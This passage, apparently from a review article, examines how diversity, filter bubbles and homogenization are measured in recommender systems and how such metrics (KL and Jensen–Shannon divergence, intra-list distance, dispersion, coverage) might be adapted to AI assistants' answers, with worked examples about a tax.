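A person may see little variety because they never look for any, so Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, tested what happens when users try to get out. They had a language model play 200 users twice, once as explorers who choose some things outside their usual tastes and once as passive users who rely on the recommender. Their score, Bubble Escape Potential, is the number of categories the system shows the explorers divided by the number it shows the passive users, averaged over eight rounds. If explorers see 12 categories and passive users see 10, the score is 1.2. A score of 1 means that trying to escape makes no difference.

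More accurate recommenders tended to have lower scores. On film data, an accurate model called TiCoSeRec scored 1.24, while random recommendations scored 1.35. When random items were mixed into the recommendations of two models, their scores fell slightly as the random share rose to 30% and recovered only at about 70%.

The score for random recommendations is suspicious, though. A random recommender ignores what users do, so explorers and passive users should see equally varied lists, and the score should be close to 1. Feng and colleagues also made the explorers more active, so the explorers may have looked at more recommendations. The score also stays the same if both groups see proportionally more. A system that shows explorers two categories and passive users one scores 2, which is higher than the 1.2 for a system that shows them 12 and 10. The score cannot detect homogenization because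 it doesn't compare users with one another.

The idea nevertheless suits AI assistants, because users can explore simply by asking for alternatives, as Kirsten and colleagues did.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured variety within and between users separately. They studied generative recommenders, which use a technique from language models to generate a product's code piece by piece instead of scoring every product in the catalogue. They simulated about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper saw five products and chose one, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on those choices. They measured each shopper's range by the entropy of the product categories, and overlap between shoppers by the average Jaccard index.

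For office products, the overlap after 15 rounds was 0.223 and 0.138 with two conventional models, and 0.108 and 0.064 with two generative ones. The range of categories each shopper saw also fell most sharply early on with the conventional models, so narrowing and homogenization went together. The results for toys were less consistent, since one generative model had the lowest overlap (0.014) and the other the highest (0.057). The Gini coefficient rose for all four models on both datasets. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not check their simulated shoppers against real ones, so small differences between the models may be due to chance. The software recommends products rather than answering questions, so the results do not transfer directly to assistants.

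### What to expect from an AI assistant

If an assistant answers a question the same way for everyone, inter-user diversity should fall, and so should the filter-bubble effect. People will read more similar things, as with the popularity ranking in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. Whether each person's range widens or narrows depends on how broad the shared answer is compared with what that person used to read. Inter-user diversity will not fall to 0, because people ask different questions and still get information elsewhere.

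An assistant that remembers its users is more likely to narrow each person's range while keeping people different from one another, which strengthens the filter-bubble effect. *MemBubble* (2026) offers some evidence that memory narrows each person's range. The paper tested six language models with five kinds of memory, on 1,000 cases built from real conversations, and found that memory widely reduced the diversity of responses. It warns of an assistant that stores a user's frustration and then keeps suggesting negative stories about people from abroad. For memory to also keep people different from one another, different users' memories must pull the answers in different directions.

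*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly treats filter bubbles as the risk of personalized models and homogenization as the risk of models trained on everyone's pooled preferences. It favours personalization within limits, with explicit requirements for diversity. But one assistant could produce both effects. For example, it might give supporters and opponents of a tax the same four facts, framed to suit each side. A metric comparing viewpoints would then indicate a filter bubble, while one comparing factual claims would indicate homogenization.

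## What range of views should a system show?

A diversity score does not show whether a system is doing well until somebody decides what the score should be. Suppose an assistant devotes 70% of its answer about a tax to the arguments in favour. If 70% of the public supports the tax, that share is fair for an assistant meant to reflect public opinion, but unfair for one meant to give each side equal space. Measuring the answer more carefully will not show which of these aims the assistant should have.

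Vrijenhoek and colleagues also tried to close the gap they described between technical scores and what people who study democracy want from diversity. In *Recommenders with a mission*, they take four theories of democracy, work out what kind of news people should read under each, and derive five metrics from the results.

### Four theories of democracy

In the liberal theory, people know best what they need. A liberal recommender follows readers' tastes in both subject and style. It should tell them about major issues, especially around elections, but can otherwise show them only cat videos and celebrity news if that is what they want.

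In the participatory theory, citizens should take part in public life. A system should therefore show all readers the same important topics, in articles that suit their reading ability, and give more space to widely held opinions than to rare ones.

In the deliberative theory, people form their opinions by comparing them with opposing ones. A deliberative recommender gives all opinions equal space and selects for a calm, impartial tone.

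Supporters of the critical theory object that calm debate can hide inequality. A critical recommender gives extra space to marginalized people and their opinions, and allows angry or provocative writing.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not say which theory is best. They think each news organization should choose one that fits its own mission.

### The five metrics

Calibration is how closely the recommendations match a reader's history:

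calibration = Σ r(c) log(r(c) / q(c))

Here r(c) is the share of category c in what the reader has read, and q(c) is its share in the recommendations. The categories can be topics or levels of difficulty. This formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. It is 0 if the two sets are identical, and it has no upper limit.

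Representation applies the same formula to opinions:

representation = Σ p(o) log(p(o) / q(o))

Here, q(o) is the share of opinion o in the recommendations and p(o) is its target share, which depends on the theory. A participatory recommender should match the mix of opinions in the pool of articles it could choose from. A deliberative one should give every opinion the same share, and a critical one should invert the pool's proportions so that the rarest opinion gets the most space. Under all three theories, a score near 0 is best because it means the recommendations are close to the target shares.

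Fragmentation is how little different users' news overlaps. It treats all articles about the same event as one story and compares users' ranked lists of stories by rank-biased overlap (RBO):

RBO = (1 − s) × Σ s^(d−1) × A(d)

A(d) is the share of the top d stories that two lists have in common, and the sum runs over every depth d, starting at 1. The number s, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink down the list. Fragmentation is 1 − RBO, averaged over all pairs of users. It is 0 when everyone sees the same stories in the same order and 1 when no two users share any. If s is 0.9 and two very long lists differ only in that their first two stories are swapped, fragmentation is 0.1. If the ninth and tenth stories are swapped instead, it is about 0.005.

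Activation measures how emotional the recommended articles are compared with the pool. Software rates the tone of each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the metric ignores the sign, so fury and delight both count as strong emotion. The score is the average strength in the recommendations minus the average strength in the pool, divided by two. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give its range as −1 to 1, but the halving limits it to −0.5 to 0.5. They acknowledge that they cannot directly measure an article's impact on readers, and they assume that emotional writing stirs similar emotions in readers and makes them more willing to act.

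Alternative voices compares how often the recommendations mention people from minority and majority groups:

alternative voices = (q⁺ / p⁺) / (q⁻ / p⁻)

In the formula, q is the number of mentions in the recommendations and p is the number in the pool, with a plus sign for minority groups and a minus sign for majority groups. If the pool has 100 mentions of minority members and 900 of majority members, and the recommendations have 10 and 40, the score is 0.1/0.044, or 2.25. A score of 1 means the recommendations have the same ratio of minority to majority mentions as the pool. The metric counts a hostile mention of a minority the same as an interview with one of its members, which its creators call a major caveat.

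The table shows which scores are desirable under each theory. A dash means that the metric is not relevant.

| Theory | Calibration (topic) | Calibration (difficulty) | Fragmentation | Activation | Target for representation | Alternative voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Low | Low | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | High | Low | Low | Medium | Same shares as the pool | Medium |
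| Deliberative | – | – | Low | Low | Equal shares | – |
| Critical | – | – | – | High | Inverse shares | High |

A low calibration score means a close match to the reader's tastes. The score is easy to misread because the original paper's table has "High" for a close match. A liberal recommender should have high fragmentation, the metric closest to the idea of a filter bubble, because readers who follow their own interests will see different news.

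### The same answer under three targets

Suppose the opinions in a pool of articles about a tax divide 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Three assistants write about the tax. The first reproduces this mix, the second gives each opinion a third of its answer, and the third inverts the mix, which gives the opinions about 9, 30 and 61 per cent. Their representation scores, using natural logarithms, are:

| What the assistant shows | Proportional target | Equal target | Inverse target |
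|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20 and 10% | 0 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| A third each | 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 9, 30 and 61% | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0 |

Each assistant is perfect under one theory and wrong under the other two. A critic who says that the first assistant is biased towards the majority and a defender who says that it is accurate may agree completely about what it wrote. (Whether false opinions deserve any share at all is a separate question.)

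The example also shows two weaknesses of KL divergence. The first and second assistants are 0.32 apart in one direction and 0.30 in the other, but a distance should be the same both ways. The score is also infinite if an assistant leaves an opinion out, because that opinion's share is 0 and the formula divides by it. The usual remedy is to mix a little of the target into the answer before calculating. If an assistant presents only the majority opinion, the score is 1.13 when the mixture contains 1% of the proportional target and 1.82 when it contains 0.1%. The score for one-sided answers, which matter most here, therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary setting.

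### RADio and the problem of direction

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, set out to correct two faults in the five metrics. The scores had different ranges, which made them hard to compare and to explain to editors, and only fragmentation took the order of the articles into account. RADio replaces all five formulas with one, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

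P and Q are the two sets of proportions, M is their average, and H is entropy. RADio uses the square root of this quantity, which always lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both directions. The first and second assistants are now 0.33 apart. An answer containing only the majority opinion is about 0.41 from the pool, and the technical setting hardly changes this.

To account for order, RADio gives the first article in a list a weight of 1, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. This makes sense for a news site, where few people scroll to the bottom, but it would be a strong assumption for an assistant. If an answer covers three opinions at equal length, these weights turn the shares into 55, 27 and 18 per cent, and the answer misses a target of equal shares by 0.19. The weights would be right if most people stopped reading after the first paragraph or so, but this would need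 testing.

The shared formula also doesn't show in which direction the recommendations differ from the pool. The old activation score was positive when they were more emotional than the pool and negative when they were calmer, whereas a divergence shows only that they differ. Similarly, the new alternative voices score can rise because minorities appear more often than in the pool or because they appear less often.

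Representation has the same problem. The 2020 paper changed the target distribution to suit the theory and always aimed for a divergence of 0 from that target. It warned that maximizing divergence from the pool would not be enough. RADio measures distance from the pool, and in an extended version of the paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) suggest that a news site with critical aims should look for a high score. But in the tax example, a site that did so would choose the answer with only the majority opinion (0.41) over the answer with equal shares (0.33), which leaves out both minority opinions.

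The extended paper tests RADio on MSN News data with four neural-network recommenders, a popularity ranking and a random selection. The random selection diverged most on every metric. For representation it scored 0.26, while the others scored between 0.12 and 0.14. This is surprising, because a random selection should resemble the pool on average. It may be partly because RADio scores each short list separately and then averages the scores, but the other systems' lists were just as short.

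For assistants too, the result depends on whether divergence is measured across all answers together or averaged over individual answers. Suppose ten people ask about the tax and each gets a single opinion. Seven get the most common one, two get the second most common and one gets the least common. Together, the answers match the pool exactly, but individually they diverge from it by 0.53 on average. According to the 2020 paper, the recommendations as a whole should be balanced but individual lists need not be, yet its formula also averages over individual lists. For an assistant, both figures would be worth reporting.

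Vrijenhoek and colleagues list further limits in the extended paper. The formula treats all opinions as equally different, so two left-wing parties are as far apart as the far left and the far right. As with ILD, the results depend on the choice of categories. Average topic calibration was around 0.6 with broad news categories and around 0.8 with narrower ones. The labels can also be crude, as when their software labeled a person a minority voice if it could not link the name to a Wikipedia page, which they call a large oversimplification.

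### Targets and frames in newer work

By 2025, researchers were building recommenders to meet a diversity target as well as measuring existing ones. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, describe software that lets editors set a target mix of articles and then looks for 20 that fit it. For a Danish newspaper, they chose a deliberative mix in which 15% of articles mention only government parties, 15% only opposition parties, 15% both, 15% independent or foreign parties, and 40% no party. They stress that this is only one of many possible versions of deliberative diversity. Editors would have to justify the 40% figure, but readers and critics can see it and dispute it.

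Their results show that a metric measuring distance from the pool can favor a recommender that misses its target mix. They set the ideal representation score at 1, the greatest possible divergence, which no recommender can reach because its list would need to have nothing in common with the pool it came from. Their own software matched the intended party mix on both ILD and the Gini coefficient and scored 0.556 for representation. A conventional recommender with re-ordered lists missed the intended mix but scored 0.575, closer to the supposed ideal.

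Other work has changed the metrics to count media frames, the angles from which articles tell a story. An article about immigration, for example, might treat it as a matter of jobs, crime or fairness. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, sorted Brazilian and Danish news into 15 frames and built a recommender with a setting that favours either familiar or unfamiliar frames. With the Brazilian news, the strongest preference for unfamiliar frames raised divergence from the pool from 0.45 to 0.50, but reduced accuracy (the chance of ranking an article the user clicked above one they did not) from 78% to 67%.

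With the Danish news, the divergence was highest, at 0.74, when the recommender most strongly favoured familiar frames, compared with 0.71 when it most strongly favoured unfamiliar ones. This is probably because divergence measures how much a list differs from the pool but not in which direction, so a list full of a reader's favourite frames can also score highly. The scores are also uncertain, because the software that identified the frames was right for only 53% of articles in a Portuguese test set.

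Dattawad and colleagues used the pool's own mix of frames for comparison. They argue that this mix reflects the source's editorial balance, and that equal shares would impose a view of what news should be like that may not suit every context. But the pool's mix also results from choices. Their software labelled 33% of the Danish articles as about morality, compared with 10% of the Brazilian ones. A recommender that copied its pool would score 0 in both countries while showing people very different news.

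The names of the metrics no longer reliably indicate what they measure. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses "alternative voices" for the difference between the frames in the recommendations and those in a user's history, although that difference has nothing to do with minorities.

### What practitioners mean by diversity

For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people who run recommender systems at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organization and a library. They also asked each person to choose a diverse set of five items from a list of fifteen.

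The interviewees used four methods. Most chose items that differed from one another, which is what ILD measures. Some looked for variety within a single item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. Some thought about the user, and wanted either to serve unusual tastes or to show people something outside their usual range. Others wanted the selection to reflect society, for example by showing parties in proportion to their size, or to counterbalance society by favouring groups that get little attention. These last two aims correspond to the proportional and inverse targets, although the interviewees did not use formulas.

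People disagreed within organizations as well. The broadcaster wanted viewers both to recognize themselves in its programmes and to learn about people unlike them. One employee said that colleagues confused giving different people different recommendations with showing several perspectives on one topic. At the library, some were happy for readers to stick to comics and manga, while others wanted to push them towards more literary books.

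Interviewees often said that a selection should be "diverse enough", which again requires something to compare it with. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition is unlikely and that each organization should explain what it means by the word. The interviews show that practitioners do not share one definition, although a sample of twelve people, eleven of them white and nine of them men, cannot show which ideas are most common.

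Of the four methods, variety within a single item fits an assistant best, because a user usually gets one answer instead of a list. An assistant's makers could also choose between reflecting society and counterbalancing it, but they would then need to know what mix of opinions to reflect or counterbalance.

### Does an assistant have a pool?

A news recommender chooses from a definite pool of articles on a given day. An assistant has several possible equivalents of this pool, but none is satisfactory.

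The text that a model learned from has drawbacks as a standard for the range of views the model should show. The model does not pick passages from this text when it answers, and outsiders usually cannot inspect it. An opinion's share of the text also depends on how much its supporters write, so a small group of prolific bloggers could outweigh a large group of people who never post anything.

It would be circular to ask the assistant the same question a thousand times and treat all its answers as the pool. If an assistant always gave the same opinion, each answer would match the pool perfectly and score 0.

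When an assistant searches the web before answering, the pages it finds are a real pool, and one could check whether the answer reflects the opinions in them. But the search engine has already selected those pages, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that, even for news, their metrics cannot detect bias in the pool itself.

The extended RADio paper suggests taking the target from outside the system, for example from the output of other news organizations or the distribution of parties in government. For an assistant, the target could come from opinion polls. Polls exist for a national tax, but not for whether one primary school should abolish homework. They also measure how many people support a view, not their reasons for it, and an assistant with users in many countries would need to know whose public opinion to reflect.

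Some researchers compare assistants' output with what people write. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes several such tests. One, PluralEval, groups the opinions in ordinary online discussions and checks which of those groups an assistant's answers express. Another, by Majer and colleagues, compares a model's output on books with an equally large sample of human reviews. That sample is probably the closest thing to a pool of views with known shares, but it only covers people who write book reviews.

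Another approach does not use shares. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models for "Overton pluralism", which means presenting the range of views that a society considers acceptable or viable at the time, instead of a single answer. The score then measures coverage, or how many of the views on a reference list appear in the answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a test must also reject views that nobody supports and count paraphrases only once. The reference list depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible, and the paper suggests allowing different lists for different groups.

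This approach doesn't need the missing pool, but it loses the distinctions that the democratic metrics were designed to make. All three assistants in the tax example mention all three opinions, so each gets the maximum coverage score.

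## When do the metrics give misleading scores?

A metric may rate a narrow selection of views above a broad one, so researchers can get misleading results even when they agree on what range of views a system should show. Intra-list distance (ILD) does this in an example with only four views.

### Two extremes can outscore a full range

ILD can be higher for an answer that presents two positions than for one that presents four. Suppose every view about a tax has a position between 0 (completely against) and 1 (completely in favour), and the distance between two views is the difference between their positions. One assistant presents two views at 0 and two at 1. Four of the six pairs are at a distance of 1 and two are at 0, so the ILD is 4/6, or 0.67. Another assistant presents views at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The six distances add up to 10/3, so the ILD is 0.56.

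ILD is highest when views are split evenly between the two extremes, because each gap between neighbouring views counts once for every pair it separates. With four views, the middle gap separates four pairs, while each outer gap separates only three. Widening the middle gap at the expense of the outer ones therefore raises ILD, which peaks when two views sit at each end of the scale. With 100 views, an even split between the extremes has an ILD of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for an even spread.

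*A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) compares ILD with dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items in a list. Dispersion ranks the two answers correctly, with 0 for the polarised one and 1/3 for the evenly spread one. But it depends only on the closest pair. An answer with views at 0, 0.01, 0.99 and 1 has a dispersion of 0.01, and so does an answer with views at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which opposes the tax throughout.

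Their main theorem bounds how low one score can be when items are chosen to maximize the other. If a set has the highest possible dispersion, its ILD is at least d/D of the highest possible ILD, where d is the set's dispersion and D is the largest distance between any two available items. For four views on the opinion scale, this guarantees at least a third of the best ILD, and the evenly spread answer gets 83% of it. There is no guarantee in the other direction, because a set with the highest possible ILD can have a dispersion of 0. The proof of this uses points on a line, much like the example above.

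Ohsaka and Togashi then tested 3,000 films from MovieLens and 720 magazine subscriptions from Amazon. Their software picked up to 128 items one at a time, always adding the item that gave the highest score. They measured the distance between items in two ways: by genre or product category, and by which users had chosen them. On average, sets picked for dispersion had 94–98% of the ILD that the software reached when picking for ILD directly. Sets picked for ILD had only 15–42% as much dispersion as those picked for dispersion. When the software picked films for ILD by genre, the set included films with identical genres by the 23rd pick.

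Dispersion is a good guide for choosing varied items but a poor measure of long lists, because a long list nearly always contains two items that coincide, which makes the score 0.

As a compromise, Ohsaka and Togashi propose Gaussian ILD, which replaces each distance d in the average with

√(2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2σ²))

The number σ controls how far apart two items must be before extra distance stops mattering much. With a large σ the score behaves like ILD, and with a very small one it behaves like dispersion.

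| Positions of the four views | ILD | Dispersion | Gaussian ILD, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian ILD, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 0.52 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.99, 1 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The evenly spread answer scores higher than the polarised one when σ is 0.25, but lower when σ is 1. Anyone using this score has to decide how different two views must be before they count as fully different, and that decision can change which answer ranks higher.

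Ohsaka and Togashi adjust σ to the items already chosen instead of fixing it. On the film and magazine data, the resulting sets had at least 97% of the ILD of sets picked for ILD, and 36–93% of the dispersion of sets picked for dispersion. But different sets then have different values of σ, so their scores are not comparable, and a random selection can score highest. The method is useful for building a varied list but not for judging which of two assistants is more varied. A simple precaution when comparing assistants is to report the number of distinct views alongside ILD, which would make the polarised answer easy to spot.

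### No metric has every desirable property

One way to look for a better formula is to list the properties a diversity score should have, then search for a score that has them all. In *An Axiomatic Approach for Result Diversification*, Gollapudi and Sharma (2009) tried this for search engines, which have to choose results that are both relevant and varied. They listed eight properties, or axioms, including that adding a result should never lower the score and that the score should depend on both relevance and variety. Another axiom, stability, requires the best list of five results to contain the best list of four.

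Their theorem states that no function satisfies all eight axioms. Scores based on the sum of distances or on the smallest distance both violate stability. On the opinion scale, for example, the three views with the highest dispersion are at 0, 1/2 and 1, but the best four are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the view at 1/2 is dropped. This would be awkward for a search engine, because results would vanish when a user asked for a longer list. It matters much less when the goal is only to measure an assistant's answers, so the theorem is a smaller obstacle there.

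Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, use three axioms that apply more directly to measurement. If two items move further apart and nothing else changes, the score should rise. Replacing a duplicate with something new should also raise the score, and a tiny change in the distances should not make it jump. None of the 14 existing measures they checked satisfies all three axioms. ILD fails only the axiom about duplicates, while dispersion satisfies only the one about jumps. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set, fails the first axiom. In one example, moving one of three items away from the other two lowers the score from 1.94 to 1.92.

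Mironov and Prokhorenkova also constructed two measures that do satisfy all three axioms. One of them, MultiDimVolume, multiplies the distances between the items in each possible group of two or more items, then adds up the largest product for each group size. A group with a duplicate has a product of 0, so the polarised answer about the tax scores 1, from its pairs alone. The evenly spread answer scores 1 + 2/9 + 4/243, or 1.24.

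No known method for computing the measure stays fast as the number of items grows. The measure is easy to compute for an answer with ten views, which has only about 1,000 possible groups, but it would be impractical for a large collection of answers. The three axioms also apply only to sets with the same number of items, so they can't be used to compare an answer with three views to one with eight.

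A metric can satisfy a list of axioms and still give scores that don't make sense. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) constructs measures that satisfy four axioms but can produce counterintuitive results, which shows that a fifth axiom is needed.

### People often do not see the diversity that metrics report

A diversity metric can be mathematically sound and still not match what people mean by variety. *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations* (Jesse, Bauer and Jannach, 2022) reports four studies that tested this with 531 participants. Each participant saw three lists of seven films or recipes and rated their diversity from 1 to 5. The studies compared these ratings with intra-list similarity, which is high when ILD is low.

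For films, similarity scores based on users' past ratings matched people's impressions fairly well. People gave the recommended list with the lowest similarity an average diversity rating of 4.05, the one with the highest 3.17, and a list of Batman films 2.37. The correlation between similarity and perceived diversity was −0.39. The same method failed for recipes, where the lists with the lowest and highest similarity got nearly the same ratings (4.31 and 4.22).

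Scores based on descriptions had the opposite pattern. Comparing ingredients and cooking instructions matched people's impressions of how diverse recipes were, but comparing genres did not match their impressions for films, even though participants named genre most often when asked how they judged diversity. The film result is less certain because that study had only 55 participants, and their ratings did lean in the expected direction.

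Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, also found a weak match between diversity metrics and people's perceptions. They had 216 people place lists of films or books on a scale from least to most diverse. The software had built the lists with different amounts of diversification, and people put pairs of lists in the intended order 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when six diversity metrics and a measure of relevance all gave the same ordering for two lists, people disagreed with it in 28% of cases.

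Part of the mismatch may come from people mistaking poor recommendations for diverse ones. In one task, people were more likely to pick less relevant lists as the most diverse, and relevance predicted their choices about as well as the best diversity metric did. Participants also had different ideas of diversity. A third chose a definition in which diverse items differ from what the user has consumed before, which ILD does not measure.

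The remedy is to validate each metric with users in the setting where researchers want to use it, because a result for films may not hold for recipes, let alone for answers about tax. This is not especially expensive, since Jesse and colleagues paid participants $1.50 to $2 for about nine minutes' work. But users' impressions are the wrong standard for some purposes. Two answers may look alike to a hurried reader but make different claims, and a study of what information people receive should count that difference.

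### Categories can be too coarse or too fine

Many diversity scores are calculated from categories, so they can miss narrowing within a category. Suppose an assistant has twelve arguments about a tax, four each about the economy, fairness and practical problems. At first it uses all twelve equally often. Later it uses only one from each category, still equally often. The entropy of the categories is 1.58 bits in both cases, but the entropy of the arguments falls from 3.58 bits to 1.58.

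Yang and colleagues similarly found that repeated retraining could make simulated generative recommenders rely on fewer of the pieces from which they build product codes. Scores based only on the products shown would not reflect this narrowing. Larger models kept a wider range of pieces in use. Checking for the narrowing requires access to the model's codes, which outsiders often do not have.

Using finer categories to solve this problem can make almost any selection look diverse. In Ohsaka and Togashi's Amazon data, which had 165 product categories, randomly chosen magazines had 97% of the ILD of magazines chosen to maximize it, probably because two random magazines rarely have much in common when there are so many categories. With 18 film genres, the figure was 88%. ILD is not much use for comparing assistants when a random selection scores almost as high as the best possible one.

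Finer categories also need more answers to fill them and more careful labelling, because two wordings of one argument might fall into different categories. A sensible compromise is to report scores at two or three levels of detail and check whether the conclusions agree. The available labels are not always the right ones, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that people may end up defining diversity by whatever is easiest to count.

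### Novelty, serendipity and coverage

Popularity-based novelty gives an item the same score for every user, so a little-known cancer drug counts as novel even to an oncologist who prescribes it every week. Such errors may partly cancel out across a large population, but they matter when measuring whether an assistant broadens what a particular person knows.

The review *Recommender Systems* (2012) describes a "user-relative" version of novelty, but this is only the average popularity-based score of the items on one user's list, so it doesn't measure what the user knows. Asking people is more reliable. Jesse and colleagues had participants mark each film as one they had never heard of, had heard of or had seen. However, this method requires people to respond to every item, which would be tiresome for an assistant's answer containing dozens of claims.

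The choice of definition for serendipity can reverse a ranking. Suppose one assistant tells a parent three useful things about homework that the parent has never heard before. Another offers one useful new point and four that the parent read years ago and had not expected to need again. Herlocker and colleagues require serendipitous items to be novel, so under their definition the first assistant scores three and the second scores one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues argue that old information can count when it becomes relevant again, which raises the second assistant's score to five and leaves the first at three.

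Serendipity is still worth measuring. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a large study of an online shop in which serendipity mattered more for users' satisfaction than diversity or novelty alone. Researchers can avoid the dispute over how to define serendipity by reporting separately whether each item was new, unexpected and useful, but this requires three judgements per item and gives no single score for ranking systems.

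Bad recommendations can raise coverage, so *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) uses "correct coverage", which counts an item only if the system recommended it and at least one user clicked on it. Users usually can't click on an assistant's claims, and a click wouldn't show that a claim is true. Someone would have to check whether each claim is true before counting it, which takes far more work than counting clicks.

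### Length and embeddings

Written answers add two further problems, because they vary in length and because software has to judge how similar they are.

Jaccard distance can rate a text and an expanded version of it as more different than two texts that share half their words. If one answer uses 50 different words and another uses those 50 plus 450 more, the distance between them is 1 − 50/500, or 0.9, even though the longer answer may contain the shorter one in full. Two answers of 50 different words each that share 25 of them have a distance of 1 − 25/75, or about 0.67. Gollapudi and Sharma note that a measure of this kind becomes ineffective when documents differ greatly in length, and suggest discarding very short ones. Discarding an assistant's shortest answers would be risky, because they may well be the narrowest.

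Another common score is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" and "tax" are repeated. A long answer can therefore score lower than a short one even if it covers more ideas.

An answer's length still affects its ILD when we extract its views and ignore the wording. An answer that presents only the two extreme views on the tax has an ILD of 1. If it adds a moderate view at 0.5, its ILD falls to 0.67, although the reader now learns about three positions instead of two. Summing the distances instead of averaging them would fix this, but then padding would raise the score. If the answer with only the two extreme views repeats one of them, the sum doubles from 1 to 2.

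Comparing equal amounts of text avoids some of these distortions but cuts off whatever a long answer says near the end. For large collections of claims, statistical corrections can make samples of unequal size comparable.

Scores based on embeddings depend on the software that produces the embeddings. An embedding might place "the tax will help the poor" close to "the tax will hurt the poor", because the sentences share a topic and most of their words. ILD would then be low even though the claims are opposites. Ohsaka and Togashi also warn that selecting items by ILD tends to yield many nearly identical ones when the vectors come from neural networks, so the bias towards extremes also affects this kind of data.

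Dokoupil and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the choice of data affects ILD scores. They scored the same lists of recommendations using distances calculated from users' ratings, descriptive tags, genres or embeddings of plot summaries. The correlation between the embedding-based and tag-based scores was 0.2 for films and 0.5 for books. When people chose the most diverse of three lists, the embedding-based score was higher for their choice than for a rejected list 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 61% for the genre-based score. The researchers tested only one embedding model, originally trained to match texts with images, so another might do better.

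Opinions and arguments may be harder to compare than films. Jesse and colleagues describe earlier research in which similarity measures did much worse on news than on films and recipes. For news, comparing the full text of articles came closest to readers' sense of similarity. An assistant's answer about a tax is probably more like a news article than a recipe.

Researchers can test whether their conclusions hold with a different embedding model, which takes little beyond computing time. But models that share a weakness may agree and all be wrong. A stronger test is to have people judge whether pairs of passages make the same point, and then check whether the model's distances reflect those judgements. Each subject needs new judgements, since a model that correctly separates arguments about homework may still confuse arguments about tax.

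## How can the metrics be applied to an assistant's answers, and what do they show?

The formulas for recommender systems use items, lists, catalogues and user histories. An assistant that writes its own answers has none of these in the usual sense, so researchers have to find a substitute for each one.

| In a recommender system | Possible substitutes for an assistant | What researchers have to decide |
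|---|---|---|
| Item | A claim, a viewpoint, a named example or a cited source | When two wordings count as the same thing |
| List | One answer, many answers to one question, or the answers that many users get | Whether the score should describe one reader or a population |
| Catalogue | A reference body of text, such as web pages, essays by people or a Wikipedia list | Whose text to include |
| User history | The conversation so far and anything the assistant remembers about the user | Whether to test with a blank conversation or a realistic one |

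The choice of what to measure in place of a recommender's list can decide the result. Kirsten and colleagues collected 100 answers from each of ten models to requests such as "Write a short article about a well-known physicist". Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking all 100 times. One article about Hawking is a good answer, and the narrowness is visible only across all 100 articles.

Kirsten and colleagues also divided the number of valid names from plain requests by the number they got when they kept asking for someone new. The ratio fell as low as 0.01, or one name from plain requests for every 100 from persistent ones. A low ratio suggests that the model can produce other names but doesn't do so in response to plain requests. If even persistent requests produce few names, the model may be unable to produce more.

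The results also depend on what is used in place of the user's history. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, the paper that introduced PluralEval, reports that models cover fewer of a crowd's claims when their input includes the user's own belief. Tests with a blank conversation may therefore overstate the variety an assistant offers to people who have revealed their opinions.

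### Which metrics carry over

Metrics of diversity within a list can be applied to a single answer with some adaptation. Intra-list distance requires only a set of claims and a way to measure the distance between them, but it is still biased towards extremes. Entropy is easier to apply because it requires only each claim's share of the answer. Coverage requires a reference body of text, and a low score can mean either that the answer is narrow or that the reference contains material nobody would want in an answer.

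Measuring inter-user and intra-user diversity requires the answers that real people received. Companies have these answers, but outsiders mostly do not, so researchers usually ask an assistant the same question many times and treat each answer as if it had gone to a different person.

Novelty and serendipity are hard to apply to an assistant's answers, because both depend on what the user already knew or believed. A parent who asks for arguments against homework may have heard all of them or none, and the conversation rarely shows which. Even an assistant that remembers the parent's previous questions has no record of what the parent has read elsewhere.

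### Counting claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?*, by Dustin Wright and colleagues, applies diversity scores to claims. The researchers combined 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about" a topic, with 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as democracy and plastic waste. The rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the French Revolution. The researchers gave these requests to 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), released between late 2022 and August 2025. Each model answered each request once without sources and once with extracts from web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This produced 1.7 million answers.

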